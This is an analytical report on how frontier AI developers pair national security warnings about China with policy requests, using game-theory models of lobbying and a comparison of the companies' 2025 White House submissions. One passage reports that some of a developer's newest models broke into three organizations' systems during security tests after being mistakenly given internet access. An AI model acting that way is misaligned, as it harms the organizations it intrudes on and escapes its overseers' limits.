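# How Frontier AI Companies Use National Security Warnings to Seek Favorable Policy

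## What companies tell governments about AI, and through which channels

Frontier developers are the few companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. They answer government consultations, testify to legislatures, brief officials in private and provide models for testing. Through these channels they make capability assessments, which describe what a model can do or will soon be able to do, and threat assessments, which describe what a rival state can do or intends to do. In Washington the rival is nearly always China. The companies also ask the same officials for electricity for data centers, tax breaks, relief from regulation and favorable rules on chip sales. They often put their warnings and requests in the same document, and critics suspect that the requests influence the warnings.

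Much of the argument rests on the race narrative, which holds that the United States and China are competing for decisive leadership in AI and that slowing down means losing. President Trump adopted it in July 2025, when he declared that America had started the AI race and would win it, CIO Dive reported. Amba Kak, who co-directs a research group critical of the industry, predicted in AI Now Institute's *Trump's AI action plan to mix tech industry wishlist with culture war* that the narrative would override everything else, and that "But what about China?" would be the reply to questions about jobs, air, water and children.

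### What developers know

Governments depend on developers for information about unreleased models because officials cannot, on their own, test a model that exists only on a company's servers. Those models may be well ahead of anything on sale. Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies have internal models so powerful that many employees doubt anyone can release them safely. Congress has not passed a law requiring developers to show such models to the government, so officials learn about them from what companies tell them, tests the companies agree to, or employees who talk.

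AI developers hold strong opinions about China but usually have no better evidence than intelligence agencies do. They can download and test openly available Chinese models, but so can any government laboratory. They cannot see unreleased Chinese systems, and they have no intercepts or informants to tell them what Chinese leaders plan. In a March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI warned that China was catching up fast and gave as its example DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose model anyone could try, according to a roundup of such submissions by Just Security, an online law and policy journal.

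Developers have one private source of information, their own server logs. They can use these to spot customers attempting distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers can see from the logs what some users in China do with an American model, but they can learn much less about the capability gap, which is how far the best Chinese models trail the best American ones. Analysts usually express this gap in months.

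### The channels

Companies reach governments by at least six routes, and outsiders can follow some of them far better than others.

| Channel | Who sees the message | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Written comments | Anyone, once the agency posts them | The text, minus material the agency removes |
| Congressional testimony | Anyone, unless the committee closes the hearing | The transcript, including answers to hostile questions |
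| Letters | The recipient, and the public if either side releases them | The text, if someone releases it |
| Closed briefings | The people in the room | Usually only what participants tell reporters |
| Pre-release testing | The company and the government's testers | A count or summary, where the agency issues one |
| Advertising and political spending | Anyone, for the advertisement itself | Sums and many donors' names, though nonprofit groups can hide some |

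A closed briefing is a non-public meeting or document in which a company informs officials about capabilities or threats. In late April 2026 the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, held two such meetings on the security risk from advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos Preview. One was with technology and cybersecurity companies and the other was with trade groups. The meetings became public because two people described them to Axios, which reported them in *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). A company's claims in a closed briefing can come close to what game theorists call cheap talk, meaning claims that the speaker can make without giving anything up and that the listener cannot check.

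Pre-release testing differs from the other channels because officials run the model themselves. The main tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body formerly called the US AI Safety Institute. It announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and later revised them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then, it says, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on still unreleased models, and developers frequently supplied versions with weakened safeguards or none. It also lists a clear government understanding of "the state of international AI competition"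 among the agency's aims.

Testing helps officials because they can rely on a measurement instead of the company's word. But under a voluntary agreement, the company still influences which model the testers get, and when. Companies can also offer access in exchange for policies they want. In March 2025, OpenAI proposed a partnership in which the government would receive "learnings and access" and companies would get relief from 781 state AI bills. The law firm Mintz quoted this passage in *Trump Administration Receives 8,755 Comments for AI Action Plan*.

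### From the dominance order to the secret framework

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a freely downloadable model that came close to the best American reasoning models of the day. Three days later, Trump signed *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which made it national policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave advisers 180 days to write a plan for achieving it.

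The White House science office accepted public comments from 6 February to 15 March. Mintz gave an early count of 8,755 responses. The White House (2025) announced in April that it had published more than 10,000, and the federal computing-research office NITRD gives a final count of 10,068 after removing duplicates and off-topic submissions. NITRD also tried to remove proprietary material, so the published comments have some gaps, even though this is the most open channel.

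The administration released its AI strategy, the AI Action Plan, on 23 July 2025, with more than 90 federal policy actions. Trump signed three orders alongside it, on data center permits, AI exports and what he called "woke AI", according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). The privacy professionals' association IAPP points out in *AI in every home* that the orders bind federal agencies but the plan does not. In December 2025 Trump directed agencies to challenge state AI regulations, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). Several companies had asked for preemption, meaning federal law that overrides state law, but an executive order cannot provide that on its own.

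In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Mythos was exceptionally good at finding flaws in software, and withheld the model from the public. By early May officials were considering more oversight of new models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from an approach that had put speed first to beat China. But Trump called off a signing event planned for 21 May, telling reporters "We're leading China" and that nothing should get in the way of that lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*.

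Trump signed a revised text on 2 June without ceremony. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to build a classified process for measuring AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models counted as "covered". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order rules out mandatory licensing.

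Whether the framework is voluntary remains in dispute. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls, which are government limits on selling chips, tools or models abroad, to Mythos and its public version, Fable. This forced Anthropic to withdraw both from public access. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it received clearance for a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, concluded from these events in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework is voluntary in name only. The think tank opposes Trump, but the sequence of events supports its reading. It also means that companies now depend on officials' goodwill to launch a product, just as officials depend on the companies for information.

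The administration finished the framework by its 1 August deadline but kept it private. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cited three sources who said only participating companies would get the details. SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) listed Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta among the firms due to review a draft. Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) noted that smaller and open-source developers were largely absent from the preview. In September, 28 organizations from left and right asked Trump to publish the framework. Their letter, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), warned that sharing the text only with the largest companies could invite regulatory capture and leave Congress to legislate without knowing the administration's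 rules. The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it, including which models it covers.

Companies also continued to have private access to the president. At the end of September, six companies signed safety commitments after their chief executives met Trump. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reported that nobody announced any means of enforcing them.

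### Informing, advocacy and threat inflation

Companies use these channels to inform governments as well as to lobby them. When OpenAI showed officials what GPT-5.6 could do before its June launch, it gave them facts that they needed and could test. Google was advocating for a policy when it asked for preemption in 2025 on the ground that conflicting state rules would slow AI development. It gave its reasons in public, where opponents could answer.

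Threat inflation means presenting a danger as greater or more certain than the available evidence supports. OpenAI's 2025 comments contain a fair example. The company wanted courts and officials to treat training on copyrighted text as fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without permission. It wrote that if Chinese developers had free access to data and American ones lost fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". Losing fair use might well have hurt American companies, but nobody had evidence that one copyright doctrine would decide a contest that also depends on chips, electricity and skilled people. An executive can inflate a threat while sincerely believing the claim.

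A company's motive for issuing a warning is a good reason to check the warning, but it doesn't make the warning false. When Anthropic called Mythos too dangerous to release, it was also telling customers and investors how powerful the model was, and by late September it had published a prospectus for a stock market listing. Yet the warning appears to have been sound. In July the company admitted that some of its newest models had broken into three organizations' systems during security tests, after a mistake gave them internet access. That evidence also comes from Anthropic, but it is more believable than a boast because it is embarrassing. The warning also hurt the company, since two months after the announcement the government forced its best models off the market.

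### Three claims in a chain

The case against the companies consists of three claims: their warnings slant toward the policies they are asking for, the warnings change what officials believe and do, and that change intensifies the race between states. Each claim needs its own evidence, because one can be true when another is false, but people often treat evidence for one as evidence for all three. Officials who act on accurate warnings are doing their job, and a faster race would then be a harmful effect of true information. If officials ignore the warnings, the slant does little harm.

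Showing that companies slant their claims requires comparing those claims with independent test results, especially on the capability gap. A single error proves little, because forecasts about AI go wrong in every direction. Stronger evidence would be a pattern of errors that favor a company's request, or a company telling investors one thing and officials another. Another check is to compare companies with opposed interests. In 2025 Anthropic pressed for action against chip smuggling to China, while Google objected to the burden that export rules put on American cloud providers. If each company's description of China matches its commercial position, that is weak evidence of slant, since people may also choose their employer and strategy according to what they already believe. Formal models of lobbying can predict when exaggeration benefits a company, but they cannot establish that a particular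 company exaggerated.

Influence is harder to prove, because officials may have believed the message already. Trump made AI dominance national policy two weeks before the White House asked anyone for comments, so similarities between the comments and the Action Plan may show only agreement. The race narrative has also spread well beyond the companies. Even the 28 organizations that protested against the secret framework told Trump that openness would help keep the American lead over China. Better evidence would be an official's account of being persuaded, or a decision reversed soon after a briefing. The Mythos episode comes closest to such a reversal, but it complicates the critics' case because a company's warning seems to have moved the administration toward more oversight, and that company was the first to suffer for it. Trump's cancelled signing in May is weaker evidence. It shows that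 he used the race narrative to justify a decision, but not who, if anyone, persuaded him of it.

Showing that inflated warnings worsened the race between the United States and China requires evidence from Beijing as well as Washington. American spending, chip controls and secrecy can all grow without affecting Chinese behavior, and the two governments were rivals long before these companies had anything to sell. An analyst would have to find Chinese decisions that responded to American ones, then argue that a better-informed Washington would have acted differently. Historical cases can show that such a spiral has happened before, and models of arms races can specify the conditions for one. A list of policies that the companies requested and obtained does not show how China responded.

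## What formal models of lobbying predict when the lobbyist knows more than the official

A company gains from exaggerating a threat only if officials believe it, and officials who know what the company wants have reason to be careful. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s, using models in which a sender knows something the receiver doesn't, the receiver makes a decision, and the two want somewhat different things. In this case, the sender is a frontier AI developer telling an official how close China is to catching up.

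### Cheap talk: a worked example

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the standard model. Applied here, the state of the world is a number t between 0 and 1, where 0 means the rival is far behind and 1 means it has caught up. The company learns t, but the official initially considers every value equally likely. The company sends her a message, and she then chooses a policy y, where a higher number means more subsidies, faster permits or lighter regulation.

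The official wants the policy, y, to match the state of the world, t, so her loss is (y − t)². The company always wants somewhat more than the state of the world warrants, so its loss is (y − t − b)², where b is its bias. The official knows b. The company's message is cheap talk, so it appears in neither formula.

Suppose b is 0.05. If the official believed exact reports, a company that had seen 0.40 would report 0.45 and get the policy it wanted. The official can work this out, so she will not believe exact reports. A 2025 game theory lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare illustrates the temptation with an adviser who favors military intervention. The adviser tells the president that the conflict is really serious instead of saying "I'm interventionist".

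Vaguer messages can still be credible. Suppose the company says only that the threat is low, medium or high, and the official knows where the cut-offs lie. She sets policy at the midpoint of whichever range the company reports. The company will stick to a cut-off only if the messages on either side are equally attractive when the threat is exactly at that cut-off. Its preferred policy there (the cut-off plus b) must therefore lie halfway between the two policies that the messages would produce. This implies that each range must be 4b longer than the one below it.

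With b at 0.05, each range is 0.2 longer than the last, and the three lengths must add up to 1, so the cut-offs are about 0.133 and 0.467.

| Message | States it covers | Width of the range | Policy the official chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.067 |
| Medium | 0.133 to 0.467 | 0.333 | 0.300 |
| High | 0.467 to 1 | 0.533 | 0.733 |

A company that has seen 0.45 wants a policy of 0.50. Saying "medium" gets it 0.30, which is too low, but saying "high" would get it 0.733, which is even further from 0.50. So it truthfully says "medium".

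A fourth message is impossible because, even if the lowest range had no width, the four ranges would add up to 1.2, more than the 1 available. In general, k messages are possible only if the bias b is less than 1/(2k(k − 1)). For two messages that limit is 0.25, so at a bias of 0.25 or more the company can convey nothing, and the official does best to choose 0.5 whatever the company says.

The most alarming message is therefore the least precise. "High" covers more than half of all possible states, from a rival just under halfway to parity to one at parity. The company can be specific only when it is reassuring the official, because reassurance goes against its interest.

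The model always allows less informative outcomes as well. If the official ignores every message, the company has no reason to make its messages meaningful, and she is then right to ignore them. Both sides do better with three messages than with two or none, but the model does not guarantee that they will reach the three-message outcome. Kono and Kandori (2021), in a *Corrigendum* to the original article, found incorrect statements in the proof, repaired it and confirmed the theorem.

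### A rational official is right on average

Weighted by how often each message occurs, the three policies in the table average 0.5, which is also the average state. The official makes errors in both directions, but they are not biased toward alarm on average. Listening to the lobbyist reduces her expected loss from 0.083 to 0.016.

On average, the company does not get its extra 0.05, and its own reputation hurts it. Its expected loss is 0.018, which would fall to 0.0025 if it could commit to reporting the exact truth.

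An official who knows that companies have an interest in exaggerating will discount their claims. That interest is therefore not enough to make Washington keep overestimating China, unless something else also goes wrong.

One possibility is that the official underestimates the company's bias. If she is only uncertain about it and gives the right odds to each possible bias, she will overreact to the more biased companies and underreact to the candid ones, and her errors will cancel out. Suppose instead that she thinks the bias, b, is 0.05 when it is really 0.15. The company now says "high" whenever the state is above 0.367, and the average policy rises to 0.567. With enough reports she might notice that she hears "high" 63 percent of the time instead of the expected 53, but an official may hear only a few such reports and never learn the true state.

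Some listeners may not discount a biased adviser's recommendations at all. *The Economics of Advice* (2011), a model meant to guide the regulation of financial advisers, allows for uncertainty about how strategically sophisticated investors are. In laboratory experiments by Chung and Harbaugh, decision makers partly discounted recommendations, and most subjects were somewhat reluctant to lie. Making the experts' incentives transparent could improve communication but did not guarantee unbiased advice. Officials who deal with lobbyists every week may be harder to fool than these experimental subjects.

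The official may also share the company's bias. If she too wants more than the facts warrant, the company can tell her the exact truth and still get the policy it wants. Abiri (2025) describes something like this in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, which argues that companies use national security rhetoric against regulation because they want freedom from oversight, and that politicians use it because they want a simple story. If Abiri is right, giving officials better information about China would do little to change policy.

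Critics often point to evidence that only the company can check, such as the performance of an unreleased model. This secrecy matters because it keeps the official from discovering her own mistakes. In the cheap talk model, she can check nothing and is still right on average, but an official who underestimates the company's bias and never sees the true state has no occasion to correct herself.

An official can also go wrong in a simpler way, by treating a developer's knowledge of AI as knowledge of China.

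### True facts, selectively told

In the models so far, the company could say anything. In practice it often has evidence that an official can check, such as a test result, and must choose whether to show it. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, gives the example of a furnace salesman with a chart on which one furnace has a lower lifetime cost than another. The chart may be accurate, but a sensible customer also wonders which other charts the salesman chose not to show.

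Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each analyzed this situation in 1981, assuming, as *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* summarizes their approach, that people can withhold information but cannot lie. Suppose a company always wants a higher policy and can prove the true value of t. If it stayed silent whatever it knew, the official would assume that t was 0.5, so a company that could prove a higher value would do so. Silence would then mean that t was below 0.5. The official would assume 0.25, and every company with proof of more than 0.25 would come forward. The same reasoning repeats until only a company with the least alarming evidence has nothing to gain by speaking. Economists call this unraveling. The official learns the true value of t because she treats silence as evidence against the company's case.

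By this argument, if an AI developer has compared its best model with the best Chinese models but won't share the results, officials should suspect that the developer has a comfortable lead.

Unraveling fails in several circumstances, and most of them are common in AI policy:

- **The official doesn't know whether the company has the evidence.** If she thinks there is an even chance that it never ran the test, a company with results below about 0.41 can stay quiet and pass for one that has none.
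- **Disclosure has a cost.** Test results can reveal trade secrets or help hackers, so a company may have a good reason for silence, or a convenient one.
- **The official doesn't know which way the company leans.** In Onuchic's *Advisors with Hidden Motives* (2022), a buyer does not know how much the seller earns from a sale. Forcing the seller to reveal this can backfire, because a seller that can no longer steer the buyer may have less reason to disclose anything.
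- **The official takes silence at face value.** If she assumes 0.5 whenever she hears nothing, the company will show every result above 0.5 and hide the rest. The average policy is then 0.625, although every statement the company made was true.

The last case seems the most plausible source of lasting distortion, because a truthful lobbyist can mislead a sensible official who is too busy to ask what is missing. In the other cases, the official may learn less, but she will still be right on average if she reasons correctly about the lobbyist's silence.

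A company can also slant its evidence by choosing what to investigate. *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (Pei, 2015) changes the cheap talk model so that the sender must spend resources to learn about the state of the world. The sender then reports everything it has learned, so any slant comes from its choice of what to study. For example, a developer could report only correct findings and still slant the evidence if it searched its server logs carefully for Chinese distillation but never studied how much Chinese models improve without it.

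In his lecture notes *Cheap Talk*, Sobel (2007) treats the two models as ends of one scale. At one end the sender must tell the truth, and at the other the sender can say anything, whatever the facts. Officials can move a claim about an AI system's hacking skills toward the truthful end by testing the system, but they cannot do the same with a claim about what Beijing intends.

### When informed companies disagree

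Officials can also consult a company with the opposite interest. Suppose the policy is how tightly to restrict chip sales to China, and the state is how much those sales help the rival. A model developer that fears Chinese competition wants tighter limits than the state warrants, while a chip seller wants looser ones. If the official consulted only a chip seller with a bias of −0.05, the seller would use the mirror image of the table above, with cut-offs at 0.533 and 0.867. Its reassurances would be vague, but an admission that the sales were very harmful would be precise, and she should take it seriously.

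Asking two companies and punishing them whenever their answers differ will not reliably get an official the whole truth, because two honest companies can read the same evidence slightly differently. Lu (2017), in *Coordination-Free Equilibria in Cheap Talk Games*, requires the outcome to survive such small errors and finds that the official then cannot learn the whole truth. Consulting companies with small and opposite biases still helps.

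Competition between companies informs the official better when they have hard evidence. If a developer leaves out a test result, a chip seller will publish it, so even an official who doesn't suspect the omission will see it. *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani, 2019) likewise finds that the effects of selective disclosure depend on how strongly senders compete and how wary receivers are.

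None of this helps when the companies want the same thing. If developers and chip sellers all want faster permits for data centers, five of them making the same argument tell the official little more than one would. A public consultation can make the problem worse by inviting everyone to say how much is at stake. Kawamura models consultation with interested parties and finds that yes-or-no answers are a robust way to communicate when exaggeration is the main distortion. An agency might learn more by asking companies to choose between two options than by asking how serious the threat is.

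### Lobbying as help for allies

The models above assume that lobbyists want to change minds, but political scientists have known since the 1960s that American lobbyists spend most of their effort on legislators who already agree with them. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) tries to explain this seemingly pointless effort.

In this model, a member of Congress cares about many issues but has limited time and a small staff, so work on one issue takes time from the others. A lobbyist specializes in a single issue and can offer research, draft amendments, speeches and news of what opponents are planning. The member's opinions stay the same, but progress on the lobbyist's issue now takes less work, so the member does more on that issue.

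Hall and Deardorff compare a lobbyist's help to a matching grant. Most of it is useful only if the member's staff also put in work, for example by developing an amendment with the lobbyist and finding votes for it. This draws effort toward the lobbyist's issue and can draw it away from other people's issues, whereas a finished speech would save the member hours to spend on something else.

Hall and Deardorff predict that lobbyists will concentrate on their strongest and most productive allies, will seldom approach undecided legislators, and will leave opponents alone. They also expect lobbyists to be mostly truthful, because a lobbyist who wants the same thing as the legislator has no reason to mislead, and a reputation for lying can end a career on Capitol Hill. They expect lobbyists to try direct persuasion only when the legislator's preference is weak, a public vote is likely to settle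 the matter, and the result is in doubt.

The model describes Congress, but its logic also applies to the White House of early 2025, where AI dominance was already national policy. Officials pursuing that policy need a list of things to do about the threat from China, preferably with the details worked out, rather than a warning that the threat exists. On this account, the valuable part of a company's submission is the policy draft, and the warning mainly serves to present it.

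Hall and Deardorff acknowledge a weakness in their model, which is that allies can share a goal but disagree about how to reach it. An official might want American leadership, while a company wants American leadership through its own data centers. Where they disagree about the means, the company again has an incentive to mislead the official, and the cheap talk model applies.

Lobbying can also do harm under the subsidy account. Groups with money can provide more help, so their issues get more attention. Hall and Deardorff argue that representation can suffer as a result, even if no representative does anything wrong.

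### Capture through information

Regulatory capture is a broader idea, which *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), following the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, defines as the process by which special interests affect any form of state intervention. The article argues that AI is especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly and resources are concentrated in a few companies that know more than regulators. Officials who realize they lack expertise turn to experts, who often work for the companies concerned. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that capture can occur without corruption, since regulators find it hard not to defer to the firms they regulate.

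As early as 2023, *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* observed that the desire to stay ahead of China had given large technology companies another argument to use in lobbying. It also warned that these companies might seek more regulation, because they can afford to comply and new competitors often cannot. Strict regulation can therefore also result from regulatory capture.

Dal Bó's definition is so broad that it covers nearly all successful lobbying, including the friendly help that Hall and Deardorff describe. The legal scholar Wagner has proposed a narrower concept that is easier to test, information capture, in which well-resourced companies gain an advantage by submitting large amounts of technical material. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues looked for information capture in 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal AI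 rules and requests for information. They used language models to extract the sources each comment cited.

Comments from universities contained 2.4 times as many citations as business comments of the same length, and comments from civil society groups contained 2.3 times as many. Businesses mostly cited websites. Trade associations, which usually represent businesses, cited 1.7 times as much as businesses and relied more on law and government documents, so companies may leave the citing to them. When businesses cited their own research, 64 percent of those citations were to papers that had not yet passed peer review.

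Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone produce information capture. That seems right, but comments with few sources are still a concern because they rely on assertion and the author's standing, which puts them closer to cheap talk. The study's business category also includes many companies other than frontier developers, and companies have larger advantages in lobbying, the media and congressional testimony than in public comments.

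How lobbyists frame an issue may matter more than how much they lobby. Tran and colleagues cite Yew and Judge, who argue that technical claims about AI safety can steer oversight toward voluntary standards that suit AI companies. Tran and colleagues also cite Carpenter's warning that a rule can match an industry's wishes without the industry having captured anyone.

### Signs that would tell these accounts apart

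Each account leaves different traces, and some of them are visible from outside.

| Account | What an analyst should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| Cheap talk, known bias | Alarming claims are vague and reassuring ones specific; officials discount companies that stand to gain |
| Underestimated bias | Officials who rely on companies overrate the threat, and revise their views when they learn what a company stood to gain |
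| Shared bias | Officials held the view before the companies approached them, and accurate evidence to the contrary does not move them |
| Selective disclosure | Published facts check out, but leaks or outside tests turn up less alarming results that the company had and did not show |
| Help for allies | Meetings go mainly to sympathetic officials; company drafts reappear in policy; nobody changes sides |
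| Information capture | Agencies without their own testers adopt company definitions and thresholds, while agencies with testers depart from them |

Shared bias and help for allies are the hardest explanations to tell apart, because both predict that companies and officials will agree from the start. But if companies are subsidizing their allies, those officials should become more active on the companies' issues after the help arrives, and neglect other issues. Calendars, drafts and staff time would be better evidence of this than speeches.

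A change in what a company wants is the most useful event for detecting slant in its warnings. For example, a chip seller might lose its Chinese market for good, or a developer that wanted strict export controls might start selling through a partner in Asia. If the company soon changes its description of the Chinese threat without new evidence about China, its interests are the most likely explanation. Officials have a reason to trust a description that stays the same after it has become inconvenient for the company.

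## What the companies told the White House in March 2025, and what they asked for

The consultation on the AI Action Plan is useful for comparing companies' warnings with their requests, because four frontier developers answered the same question within about ten days. The question was a leading one. According to NITRD, the White House science office asked which actions would sustain American dominance in AI and keep burdensome requirements from hampering private companies. Two days before the deadline, Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025) reported that officials had also made clear that beating China was a major priority. Because companies that wrote about dominance and regulation were answering the question, their choice of theme is little evidence of slant. The way each company connected a particular threat to a particular request is better evidence.

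Meyer (2025) observed at the time, in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*, that the companies did not all want the same things.

### Claims and requests side by side

Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, sent the company's 15-page submission. Anthropic (2025) had sent ten pages a week earlier, and Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) was 12 pages long. Meta did not publicize its submission but gave a copy to a technology newsletter, and Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* quotes the submission's main argument. PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want* summarized Meta's requests after the government released the comments on 24 April.

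| Company | What it told the White House | What it asked for on that ground |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | State AI laws burden American companies more than Chinese ones | Relief from state rules on frontier models, in exchange for voluntary cooperation |
| OpenAI | Chinese developers will train on copyrighted work whatever the law says | Government support for fair use, at home and abroad |
| OpenAI | Investors' money will go to Chinese-backed projects if the United States is slow | Credit support, purchase guarantees, a waiver from environmental review, priority orders for power equipment |
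| OpenAI | Beijing could make DeepSeek manipulate its models or hand over user data | Limits on Chinese models and chips in data centers |
| Anthropic | Powerful AI could arrive by late 2026 or 2027 | Government testing, and tighter security at AI companies |
| Anthropic | China can still buy a chip suited to the newest training methods | Export controls on that chip, the H20 |
| Anthropic | One training run will need five gigawatts by 2027 | 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027 |
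| Google | The American lead "is not assured" | Preemption, fair use, more electricity, lighter export rules for cloud companies |
| Google | Foreign owners, some of them Chinese, could block American work with faulty patents | Easier challenges to patents |
| Meta | Controls on open models would let Chinese companies set the world's standard | No such controls |

### How strong AI is, and how close China is

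OpenAI was vague in its most alarming claim, as the cheap talk model predicts. Lehane wrote that the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing", but he didn't give its size in months or name a measure. He was more specific when he played down R1, whose reasoning he called "at best on par with several US models". The two statements are compatible, since the lead cannot be very wide if a free Chinese model matches several American ones. But Lehane offered only one measurement, and he would need at least two, from different times, to show that the lead was narrowing.

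He also listed four strategic advantages China has. The Chinese state can direct money, energy and engineers by command, and it can push countries that need infrastructure money to adopt its AI. The other two advantages come from Western law: the AI bills of individual American states, and copyright rules that leave the legality of AI training unclear or let authors opt out. OpenAI wanted the government to deal with both, so an official who accepted this threat assessment would also have accepted two of the company's requests.

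Anthropic fits the prediction less well, because its most alarming claim came with a date. It expected that "powerful AI" could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027. It defined this as systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most fields, use a computer as a person does, work on complex tasks for days or weeks, and control laboratory equipment. Anyone can check the forecast after that date, so it puts the company's reputation at some risk. However, the forecast was about the industry's own technology rather than China.

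Anthropic was fairly reassuring about DeepSeek. It had tested R1 and wrote that the model showed no direct capabilities relevant to national security. It was worried because R1 answered most questions about biological weapons, even when the tester's intent was plainly malicious, and a stronger model that also lacked safeguards might be dangerous. Anthropic also reported that its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet had made concerning improvements in helping with the development of biological weapons. This admission also advertises Claude's abilities, though this is an odd ability to advertise. A company that only wanted to frighten officials about China could have left out both the admission and the reassurance about R1.

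Google took the calmest tone. It wrote that policy would determine the outcome of a global competition, but it never mentioned DeepSeek and named China only in a passage about patents.

### State laws and government testing

OpenAI's best-known proposal was to trade access and information for relief from state laws. Companies would cooperate voluntarily with a single federal office, perhaps a remodeled AI Safety Institute, which could test models on federal premises and compare American AI with that of rivals. In return, Lehane wanted classified intelligence about threats, an easier path to government contracts, protection for company information, and relief from state rules on the security of frontier models. His example of such a rule was SB 1047, a California bill the governor had vetoed in September 2024. Lehane acknowledged in a footnote that preempting state laws would require an act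 of Congress.

He argued that states can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones, so the laws put the American companies at a disadvantage. He had a point, since a state attorney general would struggle to collect a fine from a developer in Hangzhou. But the figure of 781 bills makes the burden look larger than it was. It counts bills introduced that year, few of which were likely to become law. It also covers AI in general, while the legal protection Lehane described was for rules about frontier model security.

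If China is close behind and frontier models can help with cyberattacks, the government needs to know what those models can do, whatever happens to state law. It makes little sense for its access to that information to depend on a favor from Congress. OpenAI already had a testing agreement with the government, though, and Lehane did not threaten to end it.

Google also asked for preemption, but without mentioning China. It argued that frontier AI is properly a federal matter. Meta warned that differing state rules would raise compliance costs and stifle innovation, according to PYMNTS.

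Google also asked that developers not be held legally responsible for what customers do with their models, because a developer often cannot see or control that use. It wanted a company's home government to do any national security testing, and other countries to accept the results. This would give officials in Washington a larger role but spare American companies from repeating the tests in every foreign market.

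Anthropic made no request about state AI laws. It asked the government to keep the AI Safety Institute, develop national security tests together with AI companies, hire experts, and obtain classified computing facilities for the tests. Anthropic wrote that if the evidence then showed critical risks, the government should require developers, including Anthropic, to test for them. It reasoned that officials cannot sensibly decide whether to make testing mandatory until they can produce their own evidence. Building that capacity would be good advice even if China had no AI industry, because the need for tests depends on what the models can do.

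### Copyright

OpenAI's prediction that the race would be "effectively over" without fair use assumed that Chinese developers will use copyrighted material whatever the law says, that American developers will lose that material if courts reject fair use, and that the difference will decide the race. Lehane was probably right about the first assumption, and he added that China likely had access to all the same data already. The second is weaker, because companies could still buy licenses if a court rejected fair use. Platformer found it absurd to suggest that America would lose immediately if its companies had to pay. The newsletter's author disclosed that his partner worked at Anthropic and that he co-hosted a podcast at the New York Times, which was suing OpenAI.

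*Copyright and the AI Action Plan* (Sag, 2025) made a better case for the second step. Sag, a law professor who also answered the consultation, argued that licensing is impractical for the largest models because they are trained on so much text. Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Sag also expected developers to train models in countries with more permissive laws, and Americans to use those models anyway. So the worry about copyright extends beyond companies facing lawsuits. But those countries could include American allies, and losing some AI training to an ally is much less alarming than losing a race to China.

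The requests that accompanied OpenAI's most dramatic sentence were mild. Lehane asked the government to follow copyright lawsuits and weigh in where it saw fit, discourage other countries from imposing their rules on American companies, assess how much data those companies could get, and release more government data. Meta went further and wanted Trump to issue an executive order declaring AI training to be fair use. Google asked for fair use and for exceptions that permit the automated analysis of text and data. It gave an openly commercial reason, that these rules spare developers long and unpredictable negotiations with data owners.

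The government also received opposing comments. More than 400 people from Hollywood signed a submission saying that AI companies could simply negotiate licenses. Nearly all of the more than 9,000 individuals who commented were worried about copyright infringement, according to IAPP.

### Electricity, money and government contracts

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all wanted the government to approve power lines faster. Anthropic gave the most precise reason, projecting that by 2027 training a single frontier model would take about five gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. Its national target of 50 new gigawatts would be enough for ten such training runs at once, if none of the power went to serving customers. Anthropic warned that without this power, developers might move their work abroad, perhaps to authoritarian countries that were offering cheap energy and whose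 governments could steal or disrupt the technology.

If the forecast is right, the request follows from it. Google also considered energy the main near-term limit on new data centers, and cited a projection that their power demand from AI would grow by nearly 40 gigawatts worldwide between 2024 and 2026. But Google's agreement adds little support, because it also needs a great deal of electricity.

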